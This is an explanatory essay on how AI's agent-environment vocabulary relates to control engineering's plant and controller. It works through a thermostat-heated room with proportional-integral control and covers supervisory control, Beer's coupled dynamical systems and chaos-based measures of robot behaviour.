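# How agents differ from plant-controller systems

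## Two ways of describing a system that acts on its surroundings

Control engineering makes machines and processes behave in a wanted way, such as holding the pressure in a boiler steady or keeping an aircraft level. Control engineers divide a system into a plant and a controller. The plant is the process or machine they want to control, and they usually count its actuators, the parts that do the physical work, as part of it. The controller takes in measurements and turns them into commands to the plant. Researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics describe what looks like much the same situation in terms of an agent and its environment. The agent perceives its surroundings and acts on them, and the environment is everything outside the agent.

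Textbook writers and roboticists have disagreed about whether agents and plant-controller systems are two kinds of system or one kind with two names. A simple device like a thermostat is enough to show how their answers differ.

### One heated room, described twice

In a room with an electric heater and a wall thermostat, a control engineer would call the room and its heater the plant and the thermostat the controller. If someone turns the dial to 20 °C, that value is the reference signal, or set point, which is the value that the controlled quantity, here the air temperature, is supposed to have. A sensor measures the temperature, and the thermostat compares the reading with the set point and sends the heater a control signal, which in the simplest model can only mean "on" or "off". Engineers call this a closed loop because each command affects the output, the air temperature, and a measurement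 of that output affects the next command. Outside influences that the controller does not choose, such as a frosty night or an open door, also change the temperature and are called disturbances.

In *Intelligent Agents*, the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge describes the same system without the concept of a plant. The thermostat is the agent and the room is its environment. The sensor delivers one of two percepts (a percept is what an agent takes in at a given moment): too cold, or temperature OK. The agent can turn the heating on or off, and two rules link the percepts to these actions. If the door is open, the room may stay cold even with the heater running. Wooldridge considers this normal for an agent, since agents influence their environments without fully controlling them. He concludes, "Any control system can be viewed as an agent."

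| Control engineering | Work on agents | In the heated room |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Agent | Thermostat |
| Plant | Environment | Room with its heater |
| Measurement | Percept | Temperature reading |
| Control signal | Action | "Heating on" or "heating off" |
| Disturbance | Something the environment does by itself | Open door, frosty night |
| Reference signal (set point) | No fixed counterpart: a goal, a design objective, a reward | 20 °C on the dial |

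### The case that only the words differ

The view that the two descriptions differ only in vocabulary appears most plainly in a footnote to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's widely used textbook on reinforcement learning. In this branch of AI, a system learns from numerical rewards how to behave. Sutton and Barto remark that engineers would call the agent a controller, the environment a plant and the action a control signal, and that they chose their own terms because these are "meaningful to a wider audience". They give no technical reason. On this account, putting the engineers' terms back throughout the chapter would make it harder for some readers to follow but would not change its technical content.

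In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a description of the environment's state at each time step and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward and is in a new state. A single function, p(s′, r | s, a), describes the environment by giving the probability of the next state s′ and the reward r, given the present state s and the action a. The function is the same whether a bimetal strip, a program or a person picks the action.

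Sutton and Barto also put the boundary between agent and environment in the same place as engineers put the one between controller and plant. They count as environment anything that the agent cannot change arbitrarily, so a robot's motors, linkages and sensing hardware lie outside the agent, much as engineers count actuators as part of the plant. *Agent Systems*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, instead divides an agent into a body and a controller. The body holds the sensors and actuators, and the controller receives percepts from it and sends it commands. The controller is then only one part of the agent, and the heater could count as part of the agent's body.

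This is not a problem for the verbal view, because Sutton and Barto let the boundary between agent and environment depend on the purpose. In their example of a bioreactor, a vat of nutrients and bacteria that produces useful chemicals, the agent's actions are target temperatures and stirring rates. Lower-level control systems then drive the heating elements and motors to reach those targets. In the heated room, an agent of this kind would replace the person who turns the dial, and its action would be the thermostat's set point. So the word "agent" can apply either to the thermostat or to whatever chooses its set point.

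The footnote pairs three terms but gives no counterpart for the reference signal. Reinforcement learning expresses the goal as a reward, a number the agent receives from the environment. Sutton and Barto deliberately keep the computation of that number outside the agent because it defines the task. A thermostat's set point also comes from outside, so the two are partly similar. But a set point specifies the value to be held, while a reward only scores what has happened, and the learner has to find out what earns a good score.

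Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose 1995 textbook gave AI its most quoted definition of an agent, take a more philosophical version of the same position. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) quotes them as describing the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems", not a way to divide everything into agents and non-agents. If they are right, nobody can find out whether a thermostat is really an agent, only whether it is useful to treat it as one.

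Both vocabularies fit the thermostat, but this is weak evidence that thermostats belong with animals or mobile robots, because the language of agents also fits a light switch. *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995), a survey of the field, quotes the computer scientist Yoav Shoham on this example. One can coherently treat the switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current when, and only when, it believes that we want current. Nothing the switch does will ever contradict this description. Shoham objects that it "does not buy us anything", since we already understand the mechanism and have a simpler account of it. One vocabulary may still fit better than the other for systems that do more than a thermostat.

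### A definition by what the system can do

In 1995, Tim Smithers, who worked on autonomous robots, defined agent systems by what they can do. In his definition, quoted in *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009), agent systems can "initiate, sustain, and maintain an ongoing and continuous interaction with their environment", and this interaction is essential to their normal functioning. Whether a system has this capacity does not depend on who observes it or which description they find convenient.

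The claim is also very compressed. It does not distinguish sustaining from maintaining, and "initiate" could mean anything from closing a switch to having a reason to act. Barandiaran and colleagues complain that most definitions of the period rely on intuitive notions such as action and goal without explaining them, and they propose three conditions instead: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

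Smithers was joining a dispute about AI that had little to do with control engineers. The definition comes from a chapter titled "Are Autonomous Agents Information Processing Systems?", in a volume edited by Steels and Brooks on artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in programs and machines, as a route to artificial intelligence. The volume also includes an essay by Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who had become the best-known critic of the older AI. Brooks (1991) argued in *Intelligence Without Reason* that the standard design of computers had shaped AI's models of thought, and that intelligence in biological systems is completely different. Others in this movement treated the nervous system, body and surroundings as one system and explained behaviour by the detailed interactions among them. Later writers cite a 1994 paper by Smithers for that idea, alongside earlier work by Randall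 Beer.

Maes (1994), in *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents*, dates the new wave to 1985 and describes it as a reaction against traditional AI. In Maes's account, a human operator of a traditional system notices a problem, describes it in the system's symbolic language, receives a symbolic answer and carries it out. The system is inactive until the operator poses a problem. An autonomous agent has its own sensors and actuators, and it must monitor its environment and work out for itself which problem to deal with next. Maes adds that some researchers were unimpressed and thought the approach was not very different from what they were already doing, so a version of the "mere vocabulary" objection was also raised within AI.

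The word "initiate" has a fairly clear meaning when we compare an agent with a program that waits for its operator, but much less so when we compare an agent with a thermostat, which senses the room's temperature and controls the heater without anyone giving it a problem to solve. If Smithers, like Maes, was contrasting agents with expert systems, the definition was meant to exclude expert systems, and whether it also excludes controllers is an open question.

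The robots of the time suggest one difference, which is that an agent may depend on its own behaviour to keep running. *The Origins of Intelligence in Artificial Systems* (Steels, 1995) describes a group of robots built from electronics and Lego bricks, each with about a dozen sensors, two motors and batteries that it could recharge by sliding into a charging station. *When are robots intelligent autonomous agents?* (Steels, 1995) ties intelligence to whether a system's behaviour contributes to its own maintenance. A robot of this sort will stop if it never finds the charging station, whereas the thermostat draws its current however badly it heats the room.

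### Which definitions let the thermostat in

Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as "perceiving its environment through sensors and acting upon that ...". A thermostat meets this definition. Franklin and Graesser point out that every computer program does too, if any input counts as sensing and any output as acting. Their own definition is narrower, but they concede that a thermostat still meets it.

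It is harder to count a thermostat as an agent under Maes's definition. In the 1994 paper, an agent tries to fulfil a set of goals in a complex, dynamic environment, and it is autonomous if it decides for itself how to relate sensor data to motor commands. A room with people going in and out is dynamic but hardly complex, and the thermostat has only one goal. The bigger problem is autonomy, because the manufacturer fixed the rule that links reading to command. However, Maes also allows goals to be needs that the agent must keep within certain zones, which is close to what a thermostat does with temperature. A 1995 version of the definition refers to goals or tasks "for which they are designed", so the designer can set the goal. The thermostat probably falls slightly short on both complexity and autonomy.

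A thermostat more clearly fails to qualify as an agent under what Wooldridge and Jennings call the weak notion of agency, which they present as relatively uncontentious. A system must operate without direct intervention and have some control over its actions and internal state. It must also respond in good time to changes around it, interact with other agents through a communication language, and be pro-active, taking the initiative in pursuit of goals rather than only responding to its environment. A thermostat responds in time and, on a generous reading, operates independently, but it has no communication language and only responds to its environment.

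Wooldridge, writing alone, later adopted a looser definition, under which an agent is any computer system in some environment that can act autonomously there to meet its design objectives. A thermostat meets this definition. Pro-activeness, social ability and responsiveness are now required only of an "intelligent" agent, so the requirements that had excluded the thermostat from agents in general now exclude it only from intelligent agents. Since the definition changed and thermostats did not, this is the best evidence in the literature on definitions that part of the dispute is about words. It is not evidence that initiative is a matter of words, since a thermostat lacks initiative under both definitions.

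The meaning of "agent" is no more settled now than it was thirty years ago. Bent (2025) argues that systems based on large language models have made an old ambiguity worse, enough to hamper evaluation and policy. Bent proposes minimum requirements for calling a system an agent, and a spectrum of further properties such as autonomy and goal complexity.

A better definition of the word would still leave open what a given system does. When the heater in the heated room comes on at night, it is unclear whether the thermostat started that exchange with the room or the person who installed it and set the dial the previous autumn did. It is also unclear what keeps the exchange going from one winter to the next, and whether the thermostat would be any worse off if it stopped. The 20 °C setting suits the people who live there. Smithers (1997), in *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents*, argued that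 true autonomy means making one's own law and not merely regulating oneself. This turns the question of whose goal a system serves into a test that most machines would fail. Another open question is whether a device that follows a rule for turning readings into commands decides anything, or whether its designer made all the decisions in advance.

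## How a plant-controller system works

A designer has already decided a lot before a thermostat sends its first command, and this is easier to see by following the signals once around the loop. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the first chapter of an engineering textbook, follows them in a house with a gas furnace. Suppose the room and the outside air are both colder than the set point when the power comes on. The thermostat's reading is below the set point, so it opens the gas valve. The furnace heats the house faster than heat leaks out, and the temperature rises until it is slightly above the set point. The thermostat then shuts the furnace off, the room cools until it is slightly below the set point, and the cycle repeats.

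The thermostat responds only to how disturbances such as frost, wind and open doors together affect the room temperature. It does not measure the disturbances themselves, so the designer does not have to predict which of them will occur.

The loop keeps the sensor's reading steady, but people may care about something else. If the thermostat hangs near a roaring fire in the living room, someone in the study will be cold. The same chapter retells a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer's reading below 300 degrees. A supervisor found the worker holding the thermometer under a cold tap while the batch overheated.

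### The heated room in numbers

An on-off thermostat never lets the temperature settle completely, so the arithmetic is simpler for an electric heater with continuously variable power. Let T be the room temperature, T_out the temperature outdoors and P the heater's power in watts. Then

C dT/dt = P − k(T − T_out)

The left side is the rate at which the room stores heat, and the right side is the heat supplied minus the heat lost. Take C = 1 MJ/K, so a million joules warm the room by one degree, and k = 100 W/K, so the room loses 100 watts for each degree it is warmer than the outdoors.

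Without feedback, someone has to set the heater to a fixed power. Holding the room at 20 °C when it is 0 °C outside takes 100 × 20 = 2,000 W. But 2,000 W only keeps this room 20 degrees warmer than the outdoors, so if it drops to −10 °C outside, the room falls to 10 °C.

With feedback, the power depends on the error, which is the gap between the set point r and the temperature. The simplest rule is proportional control, P = K(r − T). With K = 900 W/K and r = 20 °C, the room settles where the heat supplied equals the heat lost:

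900(20 − T) = 100(T − T_out), so T = 18 + 0.1 T_out

When it is 0 °C outside, the room settles at 18 °C, and at −10 °C it settles at 17 °C. A ten-degree drop outside now lowers the room temperature by one degree instead of ten. The rule also reduces the effect of unplanned changes. If an open door doubles the heat loss to 200 W/K while it is 0 °C outside, the room settles at about 16.4 °C, whereas with the fixed heater it would fall to 10 °C.

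The room still never reaches 20 °C, because this controller supplies heat only when there is an error. At exactly 20 °C the power would be zero and the room would start to cool. At 18 °C the 2-degree error produces 1,800 W, which equals the room's heat loss at that temperature. The same effect appears in the Pearson chapter's simplified cruise control for a car. Feedback cuts the effect of a 1% slope from 5 mph to about 0.05 mph, but the car now runs about 1% too slow on level ground.

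A larger K would shrink the error. In the one-equation model of the room, K could grow without limit. But real rooms and heaters respond with delays, so a controller with a large K reacts strongly to old information, which causes oscillation. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) shows this for a standard test process with three lags in a row. Gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave errors of 50%, 33% and 17%, and at a gain of 8 the system becomes unstable.

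Another remedy is to add a constant amount of power to the proportional term. Operators of early controllers adjusted this constant by hand and called it the reset value. In the heated room, 2,000 W of reset gives exactly 20 °C when it is 0 °C outside, but when the weather changes someone has to adjust it again. Integral action does the adjusting automatically by adding up the error over time:

P = K(r − T) + K_i ∫(r − T) dt

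As long as the room is too cold, the integral grows and the heater's power grows with it. Åström and Murray give a short proof that this removes the error. Suppose the power and the error both settle at constant values. If the constant error were not zero, the integral would keep growing or shrinking, and the power would not be constant. So the error must be zero. The proof assumes that the system settles, but it does not require the designer to know C or k, or the plant to be linear. With K_i = 0.25 W per kelvin per second, a one-degree error that lasts an hour adds 900 W, and a room that starts at 18 °C comes within a tenth of a degree of 20 °C in about three hours.

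| Heater | Room settles at, 0 °C outside | Room settles at, −10 °C outside |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 2,000 W | 20 °C | 10 °C |
| Proportional | 18 °C (1,800 W) | 17 °C (2,700 W) |
| Proportional, reset by hand to 2,000 W | 20 °C (2,000 W) | 19 °C (2,900 W) |
| Proportional and integral | 20 °C (2,000 W) | 20 °C (3,000 W) |

Most industrial controllers use proportional, integral and sometimes derivative terms (a derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing). Åström and Murray quote a survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers were of this kind.

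### What the designer decides beforehand

Integral action took over a job that an operator used to do by hand, but people still do several others. They need at least a rough model of the plant, since a gain that suits this room could make another room's temperature oscillate. They also choose the sensor, its place on the wall, and the type and size of heater. A 2,500 W heater cannot warm the room above 15 °C when it is −10 °C outside, whatever the control law. Integral action then makes things worse, because the sum of past errors keeps growing while the heater is at its limit. When the weather turns mild, the heater stays at full power well after the room has passed 20 °C. Engineers call this windup and add circuitry or code to prevent it.

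The designer also chooses the control law, and the designer or the user chooses the reference. Someone must also decide when the loop runs. Åström and Murray's diagram of a practical controller includes a switch between automatic and manual control. In manual control, an operator sets the control signal directly, typically with one button to raise it and another to lower it.

Adaptive control does some of this work for the designer when no accurate model of the plant is available. If a builder insulates the heated room and k falls to 50 W/K, an adaptive controller can adjust its gains to suit. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991), in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, distinguish between indirect methods, which estimate a model from data and calculate a control rule from it, and direct methods, which adjust the rule without forming a model. For the heated room, an indirect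 method would estimate C and k from a record of heater power and temperature.

Many commercial controllers have a modest version of this, which Åström and Murray call automatic tuning. A person presses a button, and the controller switches its output between two values, much as an on-off thermostat does, until the plant oscillates steadily. The controller then calculates suitable gains from the size and period of the oscillation and returns to normal operation.

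Optimal control does not need a reference. The designer specifies an objective, a quantity to make as large or as small as possible, and the method finds both the path and the commands. Sutton and colleagues give the example of a two-legged robot. An engineer may be unable to specify in advance how each limb should move, but can set the objective of moving forward, keeping balance and avoiding damage to the robot. In the heated room, the objective might be to minimize the electricity bill while keeping the room warm whenever people are in it. The controller could let an empty room cool and start heating before anyone returned, without anyone choosing a temperature for each hour.

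Reinforcement learning combines the two ideas, according to Sutton and colleagues. Their main example is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(x, a) for every state x and action a. Q(x, a) stands for the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less, if the controller takes action a now and acts in the best possible way afterwards. After each step the method corrects one estimate:

new Q(x, a) = old Q(x, a) + β [reward + γ × (highest Q in the next state) − old Q(x, a)]

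Here β sets the size of the correction and γ, a number below one, sets how much the future counts. In a finite problem, the estimates converge to the right values if β shrinks at a suitable rate and the controller keeps trying every action in every state. A thermostat that learned this way would therefore sometimes have to heat a room that was already warm.

With this method, the designer does not have to supply a plant model or a control law, but still chooses the readings that make up the state, the available actions, the reward and γ. Someone also has to install the sensor and the heater and start the program. The reward replaces the reference, but a person still specifies it. Even the learning thermostats in the Pearson chapter, which work out their own set points using a motion detector, do this because a manufacturer decided that the presence of people should matter. Organisms have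 no manufacturer, so their references need a different explanation. Adaptive and optimal methods therefore leave designers with fewer detailed decisions to make in advance, but people still decide what the system is for.

### Where the line between the parts runs

Engineers count the heater as part of the plant because, according to the Pearson chapter, process and actuator are "intimately connected" and the designer's main problem is what signal to send them. The boundary between plant and controller can run through a single device. The box on the wall contains both the controller and the sensor, whose behaviour many engineers count as part of the plant.

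Sutton and Barto's rule in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* is that whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to its environment. In the heated room, the thermostat can set its output signal to any available value. It cannot do the same with the temperature, the 20 °C set point on the dial, or the heater's actual power, which drops to zero if a fuse blows. The boundary between agent and environment is therefore at the thermostat's output terminal, and the set point is part of the environment. MathWorks' *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems Applications*, a guide for engineers, also places the set point, or reference signal, in the environment, along with the subtraction that yields the error. It matches the agent's learning algorithm with the adaptation mechanism of an adaptive controller. On that reading, a learning agent corresponds to an adaptive controller, and a plain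 thermostat corresponds only to the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions.

The rule depends on what the controller can control, not on what it knows. Sutton and Barto compare this to a Rubik's cube, which a person can understand completely and still be unable to solve. Even if a controller had a perfect model of the room, the room would still be outside the controller. As with the bioreactor, the boundary depends on what counts as an action. A driver's actions might be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, torques at the tyres, muscle twitches, or decisions about where to go. Sutton and Barto ask, in an exercise for the reader, whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these. The same question arises when an observer has to judge whether something is an agent.

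Robotics texts that split the agent into a body and a controller make the terms even harder to match. The body may act without the controller, as when someone presses a robot's stop button or a person's reflexes respond. *Agents and Environments* treats the body and the environment together as a single source of the controller's percepts and target for its commands. The plant may then be the body, the surroundings or both. When the goal is to hold a robot arm at a certain angle, the plant is the arm, which is part of the robot's body. For a thermostat, the plant is mostly the room. For a robot that pushes a crate across a floor, it is the crate and the robot's wheels and motors. Equating "plant" with "environment" is therefore right for the thermostat but wrong for many robots.

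*Agents and Environments* describes a controller by two functions. One updates a memory, which the text calls the belief state, and the other turns the memory and the current percept into a command. Proportional control needs no memory. With integral action, the belief state is a single number s, the running total of the error. At each time step of length Δt, the controller adds (r − T)Δt to s and then issues the command K(r − T) + K_i s. This is belief in a very weak sense, and the text calls its notion of belief "very general". Still, the formal description of an agent's controller fits an ordinary industrial regulator, which supports the view that the two vocabularies overlap.

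### Whether the controller is the active part

In one branch of control theory, the controller restricts what the plant can do rather than commanding it. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) deals with systems such as factories and communication networks, which change through abrupt events: a machine starts a job, finishes it, breaks down or returns from repair. The paper models the plant as a generator that produces these events spontaneously. The controller, called a supervisor, observes the events and after each one can forbid some of those that might come next. It cannot forbid uncontrollable events, such as a breakdown, and it cannot make an event happen.

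The designer specifies a set K of acceptable sequences of events. Write L for all the sequences that the plant can produce, Σ_u for the uncontrollable events, and K̄ for K together with the beginnings of all its sequences. K is controllable if

K̄Σ_u ∩ L ⊆ K̄

No uncontrollable event may lead from an acceptable beginning to an unacceptable one. If K fails this condition, it always has a largest part that satisfies it, though this part may be empty. The supervisor for that part interferes as little as possible.

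Ramadge and Wonham illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each door lets only one of the animals through, in one direction, and the supervisor can close any door except one. The animals must never be in the same room, must always be able to get back to their starting rooms, and should otherwise have as much freedom as possible. In the solution, either animal may leave its starting room first, and the supervisor then shuts the other in. The plant consists of two animals that most people would call agents, while the controller only opens and closes doors.

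The example shows that a controller can do its job without originating any of the activity, but it is much weaker evidence that plants are active in a deeper sense. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, write that uncontrollable events may occur by chance or by the system's internal "volition", and they put that word in quotation marks. Here, "spontaneous" means that the model leaves out the cause. They also explain that the word "supervisor" was meant to contrast with the usual controller, which forces things to happen, and that the theory can represent forcing too when an application needs it.

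The cybernetician Ranulph Glanville questioned whether the controller has a special position, even in a thermostat. In *Inside every white box there are two black boxes* (1982), he notes that the room temperature makes the thermostat switch. The heating partly determines that temperature, so the heating system "at least partially controls the thermostat". In *The purpose of second-order cybernetics* (2004), he argues that control lies between the switch and the boiler, because the switch turns the boiler on and off and the boiler's heat turns the switch on and off. He therefore treats "controller" and "controlled" as only roles that we assign.

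Engineers can accept that the influence is circular. The Caltech page that accompanies Åström and Murray's textbook defines feedback as an interaction in which each of two or more systems influences the other. But systems that influence each other don't necessarily control each other. When the outdoor temperature falls from 0 °C to −10 °C under proportional control, the room temperature falls by only one degree, while the heater's power rises by half, from 1,800 W to 2,700 W. If controlling something means keeping it near a given value despite disturbances, the loop controls the room temperature but not the power, which nothing in the loop keeps near any value.

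Glanville would probably reply that this still treats control as something one part does to another. In a later column, *A (Cybernetic) Musing*, Glanville describes control as the whole system maintaining a balance, and calls the whole system the thermostat. This use of the word is reasonable, but the temperature still stays steady while the power varies. Glanville also infers that if each part controls the other, both must have the same number of possible states. This fits an on-off thermostat only if we count the room as having two states, too cold and warm enough.

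A more technical challenge came from within control theory. Willems (1997), in *On Interconnections, Control, and Feedback*, analyses the ordinary device that closes a door, which consists of a spring and a damper and has some mass of its own. Let θ be the angle of the door, F_c the force from the closer and F_e the push of a person coming through. With m for the door's mass and m′, d and s for the closer's mass, damping and spring stiffness,

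door: m θ″ = F_c + F_e

closer: m′ θ″ + d θ′ + s θ = −F_c

together: (m + m′) θ″ + d θ′ + s θ = F_e

The designer picks m′, d and s so that the door shuts quickly without banging, which is a typical control problem. Physically, the door and the closer are two mechanical parts that share an angle and a force, and their roles are symmetric. The closer does not measure an angle and send back a force. If it did, it would have to calculate the door's acceleration from the measured angle, which textbooks warn against because it amplifies measurement noise. No such noise appears in a real door closer. Willems concludes that connecting one system to another is the basic idea of control, and that feedback from sensor to actuator is an important special case. He keeps the words "plant" and "controller", but says that only the system's history can justify the distinction, since the door was there first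 and someone added a closer to it.

Willems calls the usual picture extremely useful. It is often unavoidable where there are logic devices, because their signals run only one way. For example, applying a voltage to an amplifier's output does not produce the corresponding voltage at its input. An electronic thermostat is a device of this kind, although Willems thinks many temperature controllers would have been as good an example as the door closer.

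The heated room shows how both points can be right. The formula for the heater, P = K(r − T), also describes the heat that flows through a wall from a large neighbouring room at a constant 20 °C, if the wall conducts 900 W/K. As long as our room is below 20 °C, its temperature will follow the same course with the wall as with the thermostat and heater, so we cannot tell from a record of that temperature which of them is there. One way to tell them apart is to hold a cold, wet cloth against the thermostat's sensor. The heater's power then rises by 900 W for each degree by which the cloth cools the sensor, even though the room is no colder. The wall has no sensor, so the heat that flows through it depends only on the actual temperatures on its two sides.

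## Agent and environment as two coupled systems

In *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction* (1995), Randall Beer describes agents using mathematics much like that of control engineering. He models an agent and its environment as two dynamical systems that influence each other. A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule, such as a swinging pendulum. Its state is a list of numbers, such as the pendulum's angle and speed, and the path these numbers take over time is called a trajectory. The rule also contains parameters, such as the pendulum's length, which affect the motion but are not affected by it.

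Two systems are coupled if some parameters of each depend on the state of the other. When a heater runs at a fixed power, that power is a parameter of the room. When a thermostat controls the heater, the power depends on the thermostat's state, which depends on the room's temperature.

### Beer's two equations

dx_A/dt = A(x_A; S(x_E); u_A)

dx_E/dt = E(x_E; M(x_A); u_E)

x_A is the agent's state, x_E is the environment's state, and the left sides are the rates at which they change. A and E are the rules that determine those rates. The sensory function S turns the environment's state into parameters of the agent, and the motor function M turns the agent's state into parameters of the environment. u_A and u_E are the parameters that the coupling does not affect. For a cricket on a twig, x_A might include the activity of its neurons and x_E the bend of the twig. S(x_E) would be the strain on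 the sense organs in its legs, M(x_A) the force its feet exert, and u_E the stiffness of the wood.

S and M cover more than senses and muscles. Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, describes an early version of the framework and notes that the two functions should capture any effect one system has on the other's future course. If cold stiffens a robot's joints, that effect is part of S even if the robot has no thermometer.

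The effect that an agent and its environment have on each other depends partly on the state of the one being affected, so neither commands the other. A gust of wind, for example, may make an insect stumble in mid-step but hardly move it when all six feet are on the ground. Beer therefore describes agent and environment as "mutual sources of perturbation", in a passage that Wheeler quotes.

If nothing else acts on the agent and environment, their starting states determine everything that follows. Mathematicians call such a coupled system autonomous. *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains* (2023) uses the word in this sense for a robot's internal system coupled to an external one, which includes the robot's own body. This sense has little to do with autonomy as Maes or Smithers understood it. For example, two coupled pendulums are autonomous in the mathematical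 sense, but nobody would call either of them an autonomous agent.

### Why the behaviour belongs to the pair

Beer describes the agent and the environment in the same mathematical language, so one can join them into a larger system whose state consists of x_A and x_E together. An agent's behaviour is then a trajectory of this larger system, as Beer explains in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003). The agent's own rule A is not enough to determine that behaviour.

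The 2003 paper examines a simulated agent that moves left and right beneath falling objects and has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. It senses the objects with seven rays that measure distance. The agent first centres the object in its field of view and then scans back and forth across it, so what it senses depends on how it has just moved. It scored 97% on average over 10,000 random trials. But the same network always catches a diamond that starts exactly above the middle of the agent, because the network, the body and the diamond are all symmetric and nothing pushes the agent to one side.

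Something similar happens when the sea slug *Aplysia* feeds on strips of seaweed. In the model in *Predicting Adaptive Behavior in the Environment from Central Nervous System Dynamics*, the slug deals with one strip after another unless the strips are too long, in which case it gets stuck moving back and forth on the same one. The model predicted this failure before the researchers observed it in real slugs.

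An agent's brain studied alone can behave differently than it does in a moving agent, even when it receives the same input. *The situated HKB model* describes a test of this on a simulated agent whose brain is a standard equation for how two rhythms fall into step. The researchers ran the brain in isolation, then with input recorded from a freely moving agent, and finally in an agent whose movements changed its own input. With the recorded input, the brain showed amplified fluctuations that were absent in the freely moving agent, even though the input was identical. This is probably because a small deviation during playback doesn't affect the next input, so the surroundings cannot correct it.

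Treating agent and environment as one system also means the boundary between them can be moved, as it could for Sutton and Barto. Wheeler suggests drawing it around whatever a system controls, and uses an example from the biologist Richard Dawkins. A parasite of the freshwater shrimp spends a later stage of its life in muskrats. Infected shrimp leave the mud for the surface, where muskrats are more likely to eat them. The parasite causes this by acting on the shrimp's nervous system, so Wheeler places the shrimp's body inside the parasite's boundary.

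### A walking agent

In Beer's definition, an agent has adaptive fit with its environment when the trajectories of the coupled system satisfy a given constraint. The constraint might be that an animal's body temperature stays within survivable limits, or that a cleaning robot's floor is clean by evening. Because the constraint applies to the agent and environment together, the same agent can fit one environment and not another. Designing an agent means finding a rule A and functions S and M that satisfy the constraint in a given environment.

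Beer tried this on a simulated six-legged insect. Each leg has a single joint and a foot that is either up or down. When the foot is down, the leg supports the body and can push it along. When the foot is up, the same effort swings the leg through the air. A sensor measures the leg's angle.

Five neurons drive each leg. One raises or lowers the foot, two turn the leg in opposite directions, and the other two connect only to neurons. Each neuron follows the equation

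τ_i dy_i/dt = −y_i + Σ_j w_ji σ(y_j + θ_j) + I_i

The state of neuron i is y_i, and the time constant τ_i determines how slowly it changes. The weight w_ji is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i. The bias θ_j shifts the point at which neuron j becomes active, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. I_i is the input from the angle sensor. Without this input, a neuron that receives no signals from others returns to zero, but five neurons with suitable connections can produce a steady rhythm by themselves.

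Beer fixed the layout of the network but did not specify when it should lift a foot. A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, set the network's numbers. The algorithm starts from random networks, scores each by how far it moves the body forward in a fixed time, and produces new networks by recombining and altering the better ones. For one leg it finds 40 numbers: 25 connection strengths, five biases, five time constants and five strengths for the sensor's input.

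The networks that emerged depended on whether the sensor worked during the search.

| Angle sensor during the search | How the resulting network steps | What happens without the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Always available | The leg's angle brings on each phase of the step | Stepping stops |
| Never available | The network produces the rhythm by itself | Stepping continues |
| Sometimes available | The network has its own rhythm, and the sensor adjusts it | Stepping continues, but less well |

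The first kind of network shows most clearly why Beer analyses the network and leg together. If someone holds the leg still, the network settles into a constant state. When the leg can move, its changing angle keeps shifting the state the network is heading towards, so the network never comes to rest. Neither the network nor the leg produces a rhythm alone, so stepping occurs only while they are coupled.

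In the second kind, the network generates the rhythm by itself but still can't produce walking alone. If someone lifted the insect off the ground, its legs would wave in the same rhythm without moving it forward.

In *Evolution and analysis of mixed mode neural networks for walking*, Gallagher analysed nearly 400 single-leg controllers that had evolved with unreliable sensors and in bodies whose physical properties could change. All of them were of the third kind, which generates its own rhythm and also uses the sensor.

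### Putting numbers on the interaction

If behaviour is a trajectory of the robot and its environment together, one should be able to measure it without first separating the robot's part from the environment's. Smithers wanted such measures for robots and took them from the study of chaos. One was the correlation dimension, which indicates how many independent directions a movement varies in, however many variables the robot and its surroundings have.

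To estimate the dimension, one records the system's state many times, counts the pairs of recorded points that lie within a small distance of each other, then doubles the distance and counts again. The number of pairs roughly doubles if the points lie along a curve (dimension 1) and quadruples if they fill a patch of surface (dimension 2). In general the count grows by a factor of 2^D, where D is the dimension, and for chaotic movements D need not be a whole number. A robot that repeats exactly the same circuit has a dimension of 1 even if dozens of its internal variables change along the way.

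Smithers tried the approach on a simple robot behaviour and discussed its practical difficulties. A good estimate needs a long recording under steady conditions, which is hard to get from a robot whose battery is draining. Sensor noise also makes a movement appear to fill more dimensions than it does.

Ulrich Nehmzow, who had built map-making robots with Smithers, later used another measure from the same field. Nehmzow and Walker (2003), in *Quantitative Description of Robot-Environment Interaction Using Chaos Theory*, calculated Lyapunov exponents, which describe how quickly two nearly identical runs drift apart. If the runs start a small distance d₀ apart, their distance after t seconds is roughly

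d = d₀ e^(λt)

where λ is the exponent. A positive λ means that small differences grow and prediction soon fails. A negative λ means that they die out.

The robot was a wheeled Pioneer II in a square arena, and an overhead camera recorded its position every quarter of a second. The first experiment used two programs in the same arena. One made the robot follow the wall, and the other made it move like a billiard ball and turn away from obstacles. The second experiment used only the billiard-ball program and added an obstruction, either in the centre or to one side.

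| Program | Arena | Recording | Lyapunov exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall following | Empty | 54 minutes | about 0.1 per second |
| Billiard ball | Empty | 109 minutes | about 0.3 per second |
| Billiard ball | Central obstruction | 125 minutes | about 0.3 per second |
| Billiard ball | Off-centre obstruction | 136 minutes | about 0.3 per second |

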